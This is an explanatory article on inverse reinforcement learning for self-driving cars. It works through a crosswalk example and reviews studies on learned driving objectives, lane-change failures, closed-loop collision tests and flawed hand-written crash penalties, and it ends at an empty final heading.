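# Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles: pedestrian safety and ethical trade-offs in emergencies

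## How a driving objective is inferred from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. From a record of what somebody did, an IRL algorithm estimates a reward function, a numerical score under which that behaviour would have been roughly the best available. Researchers on autonomous vehicles use it to estimate how much delay human drivers accept, how hard they like to brake and how close they will pass to a pedestrian, so that a computer can plan its own driving by the same score. IRL was formulated about 25 years ago, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of self-driving designs, still lists it as one of the two main kinds of imitation learning, along with direct copying of the driver's actions.

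IRL is attractive because nobody quite knows how to write the score by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a driver balances on a highway, such as keeping a safe following distance, maintaining a reasonable speed, staying far from any pedestrians, and not changing lanes too often. Although both could drive, they could not confidently say how much each item should count. In practice, they reported, engineers adjust the numbers until the system behaves as intended. IRL replaces this adjustment with an estimate from data. It is harder to determine whether that estimate deserves trust when a pedestrian's safety depends on it.

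### A car approaches a crosswalk

When a car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, the *state* is everything the car's decision depends on, including its position and speed, where the pedestrian stands, and perhaps whether the road is wet. The *actions* are what the car can do next, such as brake, ease off or hold its speed. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the value of a policy is the average total reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards counting a little less. A *cost* is a reward with its sign reversed. The states, actions and reward function, together with the probability of each next state given the present state and action, form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for such problems.

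Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a good policy, mostly by trial and error. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define IRL as the problem of finding the reward that best explains a set of observed trajectories when the learner is given every other part of the decision process.

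That definition makes several assumptions, all somewhat doubtful at a crosswalk. It assumes that the expert follows an optimal or near-optimal policy for some reward, but real drivers get distracted. It assumes that the learner observes the trajectories perfectly, but a roof-mounted sensor may miss the glance between driver and pedestrian that settled who went first. It also assumes a form for the reward, most often a weighted sum of *features*. A feature is a measured property of the trajectory, such as delay or distance to the pedestrian, and its *weight* is the number that sets how much it counts. Without a feature for whether the pedestrian is a small child, no amount of data will produce a weight for it.

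### Where the learned score sits in the vehicle

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each action affects what the sensors detect next. In a conventional self-driving car, the loop has about five parts. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, and prediction estimates their positions over the next few seconds. A generator proposes candidate trajectories for the car, a scorer ranks them, and a controller turns the top-ranked one into steering, throttle and brake commands. IRL normally supplies only the weights in the scorer. Designers can also surround the scorer with a *safety filter*, a rule-based check that removes dangerous trajectories whatever their score.

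*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that generates candidate trajectories and scores them. The generator combines ten target speeds, from a standstill to the speed limit, with up to three lateral moves (keep the lane, change left, change right), which gives roughly 10 to 30 candidates, each five seconds long. A neural network predicts how surrounding road users would respond to each candidate. The scorer then adds up weighted features: deviation from the speed limit, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), sideways acceleration, headway to the car in front, lateral distance to other vehicles, and predicted collisions. IRL fits the weights to recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of urban driving.

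Three details of this design matter for pedestrians. First, the collision feature counts an overlap with any road user, and no feature separates a person on foot from a car, so the weights cannot give pedestrians special priority even if the drivers did. Second, Huang and colleagues dropped recordings in which the vehicle averaged less than 3 metres per second, such as when it was waiting at a red light, and this presumably removed some stops for pedestrians too. Third, the scorer can only rank the manoeuvres that the generator produces, however large the learned weights are. The hardest braking among them takes five seconds to stop the car. From 50 km/h, that averages about 2.8 metres per second squared, well short of an emergency stop.

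To fit the scorer, Huang and colleagues used only the track that the dataset marks as the self-driving car in each scene, reasoning that these tracks contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. They treat these tracks as human driving, though Waymo's software may have produced some of them.

Some vehicles have no separate scorer. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards end-to-end systems, in which one learned model turns sensor input into action and the parts become less distinct. An inferred reward can still help train such a model, but an engineer can no longer look in the planner for the weight given to proximity to a pedestrian.

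### Copying, hand-written rewards and adversarial imitation

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest alternative to IRL. The engineer collects pairs of situation and action from human driving and trains a model to output the recorded action for each situation, without specifying or inferring an objective. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish cloning, which is about "how" the expert acts, from IRL, which is about "why". The practical argument for learning the "why" is that an objective can transfer to new places. If the road layout changes, a copied action may be useless, but the objective of keeping two metres from pedestrians still makes sense, and a planner can work out what it implies in the new layout.

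With cloning, a small error takes the car slightly off the path a human would have followed and into situations that the recordings hardly contain, where the next error is likely to be larger. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. The human driver never strayed far from the lane, so the network had no examples of how to get back.

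Because of this weakness, the kind of test matters a great deal. In an *open-loop* test, the planner receives a recorded scene, and researchers measure how far its plan lies from what the recorded driver did. The plan doesn't affect the recording, so drift can't build up. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner drives in a simulator or on a road, and each action changes what happens next. Huang and colleagues scored their plans open-loop, by the distance between the end points of the three most probable plans and the recorded one, and by how often one of those three matched it. These scores measure how closely the plans resemble a human driver's. A planner could score well and still drift once in control, or score badly because it waited for a pedestrian where the recorded driver went ahead just as safely.

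Reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward avoids copying altogether, but requires the tweaking that Abbeel and Ng described. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a freeway. A designer might award +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed from the neighbouring car and −1 for one that increases it. This reward captures one aspect of a good merge, but doesn't cover leaving room behind one car without squeezing in front of the next. The designer therefore adds another term, then has to balance it against the first, and so on.

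*Adversarial imitation* lies between cloning and IRL. Its best-known form is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. GAIL trains two models against each other. A policy drives, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's driving from human recordings. The policy receives reward for driving that the discriminator classifies as human. Comparing whole stretches of driving helps limit drift. But the discriminator's output mostly serves as a training signal, and once the two kinds of driving look alike, the discriminator can barely tell them apart. Training therefore produces a policy that drives like people, but no stable objective that somebody could inspect or correct.

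### From an unknown reward to matching features

The field starts with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Ng and Russell characterised the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and found that the set is very large. It even includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then optimal. This ambiguity matters more in emergencies. To choose among the rewards that fit, they proposed a heuristic of picking one that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as widely as possible. Mario Martin's university lecture slides on the method describe this separation as the difference between the best action and the second best. Because the conditions are linear in the unknown rewards, the choice can be made with linear programming, a standard and fast kind of optimisation. At the crosswalk, this would mean choosing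 numbers that make stopping beat slowing down by as much as the limits on the reward allow, even though the driver's behaviour gives no evidence that the margin was that wide.

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform as well as the expert without finding the true reward weights. Their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights *w*. The value of a policy is then the dot product of *w* and its *feature expectations*, the average discounted totals of each feature, such as time in the right lane or number of collisions. A learned policy that matches the expert's totals therefore earns the same reward, whatever *w* is. If the two sets of totals are within a distance ε of each other, the values differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to no more than 1.

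Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outperforms it by the widest margin. Reinforcement learning then computes the best policy for those weights. The next round looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far, and the process stops when the remaining margin is below ε. The result is a set of policies. A person can pick one, or the computer can mix them so that their totals match the expert's.

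The same paper also describes a driving experiment in a simple highway simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could steer into one of three lanes or onto either verge. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. Judging by eye, the algorithm reproduced all five. For the nasty style, it inferred a positive weight on collisions, and the learned controller collided slightly more often than the human driver (0.133 against 0.117 on the paper's measure). The mathematics of IRL does not favour safety, so the inferred objective reflects whatever behaviour is demonstrated.

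In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any that were in the way. A driver indifferent to collisions should yield a collision weight of zero, but the inferred weight was 0.0094, a small reward for crashing. The nice driver's weights also look doubtful. The penalty was 0.077 for a collision and 0.044 for driving off the road to the left, and it seems unlikely that the demonstrator really considered a crash less than twice as bad as driving onto the verge. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their theory guarantees the policy's performance but guarantees nothing about the weights. That is acceptable if the goal is only a car that drives like its teacher, but it nearly rules out using the weights to measure how much a driver values a pedestrian's safety.

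### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves another gap. Many different policies, and mixtures of policies, produce the same totals, and when the demonstrations are imperfect the algorithm may need a mixture to match them at all. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, closed the gap with a principle from statistics: of all the probability distributions that fit the constraints, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is least committed to anything the constraints do not require. Applied to trajectories with matched features, the principle leads to a single formula. Written with costs, it is

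P(trajectory) = exp(−cost of that trajectory) ÷ sum of exp(−cost) over all candidates.

In this model, two trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. The model therefore allows for a driver who does something slightly worse than the best option, and treats that choice as less probable. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the entropy term as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. This is mathematically convenient, but it is still an assumption about people. A driver who habitually fails to check for pedestrians when turning right makes a systematic mistake, which the model can represent only through the weights, where it will look like a preference.

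Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, divided into about 13,000 trips. They described each route by 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. For trips the model had not seen, the route it rated most probable between the start and end points overlapped the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route and 77.7% for the strongest rival IRL method. The learned preferences therefore helped predict routes, though the gain over the nearest rival was about one percentage point. The study covered only which streets drivers take, and did not examine how they yield to other road users.

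### The crosswalk in numbers

In the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb, the car has three candidates, each described by two features, delay and proximity. Delay is measured in seconds. Proximity is measured on a made-up scale where 0 means that the car never comes near the pedestrian and 2 means that it passes close by at speed. The initial guess for the weights is 0.5 on delay and 2 on proximity.

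| Candidate | Delay (s) | Proximity | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| Slow and pass | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Keep speed | 0 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

For example, the cost of slowing is 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. The exponentials of the three negated costs are 0.135, 0.082 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.236, gives the last column.

Suppose the driver in a recording stopped. The learner adjusts the weights to make that recording more probable. For each feature, it compares the demonstrated amount with the expected amount, which is the average under the model's current probabilities. The demonstrated delay is 4 seconds. The expected delay is 0.57 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.08 × 0, or 2.64 seconds with unrounded probabilities. The driver accepted more delay than expected, so delay must bother this driver less than the current weight implies, and the learner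 lowers that weight. The demonstrated proximity is 0 and the expected proximity is 0.50. The driver kept further away than expected, so the learner raises the weight on proximity.

The gradient for each cost weight is the expected amount of that feature minus the demonstrated amount, which is −1.36 for delay and +0.50 for proximity. Ziebart and colleagues subtract in the opposite order because they use rewards instead of costs. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to about 0.36 and 2.05, and the probability of stopping rises from 0.57 to 0.69. Learning stops when the two amounts agree for every feature, because the gradient is then zero, so this method also arrives at Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

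One recording is not enough. If the learner keeps adjusting the weights to fit this single stop, the expected delay never quite reaches 4, so the delay weight keeps falling. Within eight steps it is below zero, which implies that the driver prefers to wait. Practitioners guard against this with more data and with a penalty on large weights, which Huang and colleagues also used.

Suppose instead that ten drivers meet the same pedestrian. Six stop, three slow and pass, and one keeps going at full speed. Their average delay is 2.7 seconds and their average proximity is 0.5, almost exactly what the original weights predict, so weights of 0.5 for delay and 2 for proximity are very nearly the best fit to this group. The ratio of these weights means that one unit of proximity counts as much as four seconds of delay. Ziebart and colleagues did something similar with their taxi drivers, converting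 the learned weights for turns and road types into seconds. But the ratio describes the group as a whole, and the driver who kept going also influenced it.

The size of the weights affects the probabilities, as does their ratio. Doubling both weights leaves the ranking of the three candidates unchanged, but it raises the probability of stopping from 0.57 to 0.72 and lowers that of keeping speed to about 0.01. Larger weights therefore describe more consistent drivers. Huang and colleagues allow a planner either to take the most probable trajectory or to draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With the weights in the table, a car using the first rule always stops for this pedestrian, while a car using the second drives past without slowing about one time in thirteen.

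The example ignores uncertainty about whether the pedestrian will step off the kerb. When outcomes are uncertain, the plain maximum-entropy method treats the randomness of the world as part of the driver's choice. Gleave and Toyer show that this biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Maximum *causal* entropy corrects this by counting only the randomness in the choice of action, given what the driver knew at the time, so it is the better method for modelling driving near pedestrians.

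### What deep and adversarial versions change

A weighted sum cannot express that passing one metre from a pedestrian is safe at walking pace but dangerous at 50 km/h, unless someone adds a feature that combines distance and speed. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the sum with a neural network, which can learn such combinations itself. The algorithm still compares where the demonstrator went with where the model predicts a driver would go, but it now passes the difference back through the network to adjust its parameters. *Watch This* (2016) applied the same method to path planning in urban environments, with sensor measurements as the network's input.

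The other obstacle is computing the sum over all candidates. This is easy for three or 30 options, but the set of everything a car could do over several seconds is too large to list. Guided Cost Learning, a method from 2016, estimates the sum from a sample of trajectories. Adversarial IRL uses two competing networks, as GAIL does, but structures the discriminator so that a reward can be extracted from it afterwards. Gleave and Toyer credit both methods with taking IRL from small grid worlds to continuous control of simulated robots.

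A deep reward is harder to interpret than a linear one. Huang and colleagues kept their cost function linear so that a person could inspect the weights. A deep reward has no single weight for proximity to a pedestrian, so an engineer has to probe the network's output case by case. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists interpretability among the challenges that IRL still faces in driving, along with unstable training, heavy computation and the need for large amounts of data.

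The method therefore always returns an objective, even when it is given a nasty driver's data, and the calculation alone cannot show whether that objective is a good one. Three questions need evidence from outside the algorithm. The first is whether a vehicle that plans with an inferred objective drives better in complex traffic than one that uses hand-written cost functions or copies human actions. The second is what priority drivers give pedestrians in recordings of real encounters, and how well a weight on proximity can represent it. The third is whether anyone can validate the vehicle's behavior in an emergency, when every available action carries risk and the vehicle must choose whose risk to raise.

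## Whether inferred objectives improve driving in complex traffic

A claim that an inferred objective improves driving can mean four things: the planner chooses trajectories closer to those of human drivers, collides less often in closed-loop tests, beats a hand-tuned or cloned planner on the same test, or is safer on public roads. Improvement in one sense doesn't guarantee improvement in another. Safety on public roads is what matters to pedestrians, and it has the least evidence behind it.

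Most of the relevant studies date from 2020 to 2022, before developers began building planners on large vision-language models. They are better evidence of what IRL could do then than of what the best current systems can do.

### Closer to human trajectories

Likeness to human driving is the easiest improvement to measure, because every recording shows what the driver did next. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) used this measure to test a faster way of fitting the maximum-entropy model. Their method generates a sample of plausible trajectories once, before learning begins, and uses it instead of summing over everything the car could have done.

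The data came from INTERACTION, a public set of traffic recordings, and covered two roundabouts in the United States. At one, 113 cars crossed without interacting with other road users. Wu and colleagues fitted the weights to 80 of these and tested them on the other 33. At the other roundabout, they selected 233 pairs in which one car was merging and another was already going round, and used 150 for fitting and 83 for testing. The features were speed relative to the limit, jerk, and forward and sideways acceleration. For the merging cars, they added two measures of how close the cars would get over the next second if neither changed speed.

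In the merging test, the best trajectory under the new method's learned weights was on average 0.066 metres from the one the human drove. The error was 0.14 metres for two older IRL methods using the same features, and 1.53 metres for Guided Cost Learning, which learns its own features with a neural network. The new method also had the lowest error at merging sites that none of the models had seen, at 0.072 metres, compared with 0.16 and 0.17 for the older methods and 4.69 for Guided Cost Learning. For cars driving alone in an unfamiliar place, the neural network's error reached 46.7 metres. Wu and colleagues suggest that they had too little data to train it well.

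All four methods in the experiment use IRL, so the results show which of them fits roundabout driving best, but not whether IRL beats copying the driver or setting the weights by hand. One of the measures also favoured Wu and colleagues' own method, because they used alternatives from their own sampler to compare how probable each method made the real trajectory.

In the merging test, longitudinal acceleration received a weight of 1, while the two closeness features received 0.022 and 0.007, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Because the sampler only generates collision-free paths, these weights describe how drivers choose among options that are already safe. They do not show that drivers mind braking 45 times as much as nearly hitting someone.

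Huang and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind, on 2,246 urban scenes from the Waymo recordings. Their IRL planner's error, measured as the distance between end points, was 2.78 metres. The error was 5.66 metres for a neural network that directly output a target speed and a lane decision, which is a form of cloning, and 7.59 metres for a pair of standard traffic formulas, one for speed and one for lane changes.

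The comparison behind those gaps was uneven. Huang and colleagues measured the IRL planner's error on the best of its three most probable trajectories, which usually gives a smaller error than using a single trajectory, while the cloned network and the formulas each seem to have produced only one. A fairer comparison is with another neural network that scored the same candidates using the same predictions of other road users. Its error was 2.91 metres, 13 centimetres more than the IRL planner's. This network chose the right target speed slightly more often than the IRL planner (96.6% against 95.4%) and the right lane slightly less often (89.9% against 90.1%).

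Huang and colleagues regard the scoring network as a kind of deep IRL, so the near-tie doesn't really count against either approach. It suggests that using a simple weighted sum, which a person can inspect, did not reduce likeness to human driving. This is a modest benefit.

### A driver model that crashed on real lane changes

The average distance between a predicted path and the real one can hide the errors that matter most. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) give the example of a model that predicts a collision with a car in the next lane. The predicted path may be only a short distance to the side of the real one, so an average would count it as a good prediction. They therefore proposed checking which manoeuvre a model performs before measuring how closely it matches the real one.

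They tried this on an IRL model from one of the first interaction-aware controllers, which plan a vehicle's moves by predicting how nearby human drivers will respond. The prediction assumes that each driver maximises a reward, and IRL is used to estimate the weights of that reward. Sadigh and colleagues had demonstrated the controller in simulation but had not checked the driver model against natural traffic.

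Siebinga and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They extracted 5,581 single lane changes to the left and fitted a separate set of weights to each. The weights applied to four reward features: keeping a desired speed, staying in the middle of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. The fitting failed to produce weights for 2,302 of the lane changes (41%), which left 3,279 simulated drivers.

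They then put each simulated driver back into the very scene it had learned from, at the same starting position, with perfect knowledge of where all the surrounding cars would go. It's hard to imagine an easier exam. The results were as follows:

| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
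| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

None of the human drivers in the sample had crashed or left the road. If the failed fits count as failures too, the model reproduced the human manoeuvre in about 24% of the original 5,581 cases.

Even the model's successful lane changes were riskier than the human drivers'. As the car crossed the lane line, the average inverse time to collision was 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for the humans, or roughly 2 seconds from a collision compared with 5. When the model stayed in its lane, it mostly tailgated.

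The feature for keeping away from other vehicles was a penalty zone of fixed size around each car. Human drivers changing lanes on a busy motorway often pass through the edge of that zone, because they judge the gap by relative speed as well as distance. With these features, IRL can fit this behaviour only by lowering the weight on keeping away. The simulated driver then stays in its lane, because the penalty is still higher in the next one, and drives into the slower car ahead, because the penalty for closeness is now small.

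Fitting the weights to data turned the bad feature into collisions. Siebinga and colleagues point out that hand-picked weights on the same feature would probably have only got the timing of lane changes wrong. The learning step also doesn't match the simulation, because it allows for a human who chooses imperfectly, while the simulated driver maximises the learned reward exactly.

Several choices made this model a weak representative of IRL planners, so its failure may not extend to others. It planned only five frames ahead, or a fifth of a second, which is about six metres of road at the average speed in the recordings. It therefore could not account for the benefit of moving into a slow lane now to overtake a lorry later. Siebinga and colleagues list this short horizon and the use of a single demonstration per driver among the limitations, although they doubt that more data would have made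 the features adequate.

The fitting method may also explain some of the failures. It relied on the curvature of the reward around each recorded trajectory, and failed when a quantity in that calculation had the wrong sign. Wu and colleagues had tested a related method two years earlier and found it sensitive to noisy data and to the choice of features. In nearly all the failed cases, the procedure seems to have been moving toward a reward for deviating from the driver's desired speed. Siebinga and colleagues had set that desired speed to the highest speed each car reached in the recording, which is a questionable proxy for the speed the driver wanted.

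The 40% figure shows that a driver trained with IRL can crash in the situation it was trained on, despite real demonstrations, a recognised algorithm and weights of a plausible form, but it isn't an error rate for IRL in general. Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing distance with time to collision in the feature. A planner from the same year provides an incidental test of that advice.

### Fewer collisions in closed-loop tests

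Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues built the DriveIRL planner at the self-driving company Motional. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they describe it as the first learning-based planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using IRL. It consists of a generator, a safety filter and a scorer, and only the scorer is trained.

The generator proposes between 50 and 150 trajectories, from braking at 5 metres per second squared to moderate acceleration. The safety filter keeps a trajectory only if the car could follow it for one second, then brake firmly, and still stay at least 1.5 metres from whatever is ahead, even if the other vehicles brake hard. A small neural network of about 88,700 parameters then scores the remaining trajectories using a few hand-designed features. These cover time to collision, the distance and speed of the road user ahead, jerk, sideways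 acceleration, consistency with the car's recent motion, and the speed limit.

The training data were about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, cut into 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds. Because the team mainly wanted good following behaviour, they removed scenarios with lane changes. The car drove straight in about 90% of the remaining scenarios, and in 29% it did not move. The traffic was dense, but the drivers' decisions in the dataset were mostly about speed.

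In the closed-loop test, the planner drove for ten simulated seconds in each of 3,000 held-out scenarios while the other road users replayed their recorded movements. The main baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed of the two cars.

| Planner | Front collisions | Tailgating | Comfort score | Progress score | Distance from human path |
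|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score with safety filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 |
| Learned score alone | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 |
| IDM | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 |

Distance is measured in metres, with an added penalty for pointing in a different direction from the human driver. The learned score is clearly better than the formula on this measure, but the collision results are much less clear. The percentages correspond to about 15 collisions for IDM, 9 for the learned score and 3 for the learned score with the filter. The difference between 15 and 9 could easily be chance. The difference between 15 and 3 is less likely to be chance, but IDM drove without the filter, so that comparison combines the effects of the learned score and the filter. Taken at face value, the hand-written filter prevented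 as many collisions as the learned score did. It also made the ride slightly less comfortable and the car's progress slightly slower.

The replay introduces its own distortions because other cars don't react to the planner. If the planner's vehicle stops where the human driver did not, a car behind may drive straight through it. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore counted only collisions with a vehicle in front. They regard the safety score as a lower bound on what the planner would achieve in real traffic, which is reasonable for rear-end artefacts. But replay can also hide problems, because recorded road users never swerve in alarm at something the planner did.

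Their ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of the system and retrained it, show where the collision avoidance comes from. These used 1,000 scenarios, with a collision rate of 0.1% for the full learned model:

- Without the time-to-collision feature, front collisions rose to 5.5%. This supports the advice from Delft.
- During training, the team matched each human trajectory to the nearest candidate the generator could produce. If they skipped the safety check on those candidates before matching, collisions rose to 3.6%.
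- With each feature scored separately and no interaction between them, collisions rose to 1.8%.
- Without small random disturbances to the car's starting position, the overall safety score fell from 0.925 to 0.850.

Most of these are engineering decisions made by hand. The second is especially informative because the safety check shaped the learned objective itself, and the learned score needed that check even though a skilled human driver provided the demonstrations.

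Phan-Minh and colleagues did not ablate the inferred reward by testing hand-tuned weights on the same candidates and features, with and without the filter, so their results don't show how many of the avoided collisions are due to IRL. The generator doesn't seem to be limiting the system. In a separate six-second test, the candidate closest to the human trajectory was 0.31 metres away on average, while the one the scorer selected was 1.22 metres away.

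### Against hand-tuned and cloned planners

Huang and colleagues ran the missing comparison between learned and manually tuned weights, but only open-loop. They kept the candidates and the prediction model fixed and tested three sets of weights, one from maximum-entropy IRL, one from the older maximum-margin IRL, and one tuned manually by a human expert. Both learned sets produced plans much closer to human driving than the manual weights did, and the maximum-entropy weights did slightly better than the maximum-margin ones.

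This is the clearest evidence that the inferred reward itself adds something, but the test closely matched what the learned weights were trained to do. Training rewarded the planner for picking the candidate whose end point was closest to the human one, and the main score measured the distance between end points. The expert was presumably trying to describe good driving rather than match end points.

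Prediction also made a large difference. When Huang and colleagues replaced their neural prediction model with a simple one that assumes constant speed and turning rate, the plans moved further from human driving. Using the true future movements of other road users improved the plans little compared with using their own model. They attribute the remaining error to the coarse set of candidate plans and the linear cost function. One weakness of their prediction model was that, for some unusual plans, it predicted that other vehicles would continue into a collision instead of reacting.

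More recent planners compete on shared benchmarks such as NAVSIM, which uses scenes from real driving. It scores a planner's proposed trajectory on nine items, which include at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights, progress, time to collision and comfort. Fixed weights combine the items into one number. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for this benchmark that turns camera images into a trajectory using a vision-language model, and reports second place in a 2025 competition.

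Jiang and colleagues' method learns its reward from simulator scores, not through inverse reinforcement learning as its name suggests. They first trained the planner by imitation. They then collected a wide variety of trajectories, some from clusters of human driving, and scored each one in the NAVSIM simulator. Next, they trained a second network, the "reward world model", to predict those scores from the camera images and the trajectory. Finally, they improved the planner by reinforcement learning, with the predicted scores as the reward.

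Some of the trajectories in this scheme come from human driving, but the benchmark's written rules determine which ones are good and how the items are weighted. The reward model approximates this hand-written reward, which is useful because running the simulator at every training step is slow. However, this does not test whether preferences inferred from human drivers improve a planner.

The gain from the learned reward was small. On NAVSIM's hard scenes, the planner scored 74.4 after imitation alone and 74.9 after reinforcement learning with the reward model. The best competing method in the table, GTRS-Aug, scored 74.3, and DiffusionDrive, a planner trained by imitation, scored 63.2. The finished system therefore beat DiffusionDrive by 11.7 points, of which 11.2 were already present after the imitation stage.

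The score on one item, "extended comfort", worsened from 76.0 to 72.4 during reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues had left this item out of the reward model because it needs two simulations per scene. One would expect such a drop when a planner optimises a score with something missing.

These numbers may also overstate the planner's lead over rule-based driving. The 74.9 covers only the first stage of the benchmark, while the competition score was 45.0, presumably over the whole benchmark. PDM-Closed, a planner that scores candidates by written rules, has a total of 51.3 in the same table. Its individual items are nearly all above 93, so that total probably covers the whole benchmark too. If so, PDM-Closed scored higher than the competition entry. However, PDM-Closed had perfect perception, while the competition entry had to work from camera images.

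Reinforcement learning has also done well on nuPlan, a large benchmark that includes the DriveIRL data. Jiang and colleagues cite CarPlanner, which was trained by reinforcement learning, as outperforming both imitation-trained and rule-based planners there. None of these studies compares an objective inferred from human driving with planners that perform this well, so there is little evidence that IRL produces better driving than the best alternatives.

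### What hand-written rewards get wrong

The best argument for IRL may be that the hand-designed reward functions it would replace are poor. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving software by reinforcement learning and examined the reward functions of ten of them in detail, often by writing to the researchers.

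Leaving a car parked is clearly better than setting off and crashing halfway. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough information to calculate the total reward for each outcome. Seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total, because the reward for progress outweighed the penalty for crashing.

The other two got the order right, so Knox and colleagues tested how much risk they would accept. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. At some value of *p*, the reward function is indifferent between taking the trip and staying parked:

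score for staying parked = *p* × score for success + (1 − *p*) × score for a crash.

Suppose a reward function gives 0 for staying parked, +10 for a successful trip and −50 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful trip, *p*, is 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and a crashed trip covers half of that, the car could crash once every 55 kilometres and driving would still score as well as staying parked. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 100,000.

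By this calculation, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine published rewards. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't really apply to it.

Lenient crash penalties can be defended because a learner that loses heavily for every crash may learn never to move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues accept this problem but suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. They criticise leaving the lenient penalty in the final objective. They also found that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane, that can be harmful when a car needs to move away from somebody. All eight teams that described their design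 process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the results looked satisfactory.

This is strong evidence against the reward functions researchers used in that period. It is weaker evidence about the cost functions in commercial planners, which Knox and colleagues did not review. It supports IRL only if inferred rewards do better on the same checks, and it is far from obvious that they do.

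In a maximum-entropy model, a crash penalty of 10 makes a crash about 22,000 times less probable than an otherwise equal alternative. A penalty of 100,000 makes it less probable still, but recordings without crashes provide little evidence for choosing between the two values, and the usual regularization, which discourages large weights, favours the smaller one. The difference matters when the outcome is uncertain. A 1% chance of a crash adds 0.1 to the expected penalty in one case and 1,000 in the other, so only a planner with the smaller value would take that chance to save a little time. Recordings can narrow down the value only if they contain plenty of choices in which drivers accepted or refused small risks, and if the features measure those risks properly.

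Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate a learned reward fully without knowing the true objective, which nobody knows for driving. They call blind trust in learned rewards "particularly unacceptable" in safety-critical uses, but suggest running their checks on these rewards as a partial test. Neither Phan-Minh and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report running these checks. Doing so would take some work, because their scores compare manoeuvres of a few seconds and do not cover the option of not driving.

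IRL still requires trial and error. Phan-Minh and colleagues derived the thresholds in their safety metrics from expert driving, then adjusted them based on what worked on the road. Siebinga and colleagues searched for the shapes of their features by counting how often the simulated driver behaved acceptably on 15 demonstrations. Engineers who use IRL no longer tune the weights directly, but they still tune the features, the candidates and the filter, any of which can determine whether the car crashes.

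### On the Las Vegas Strip

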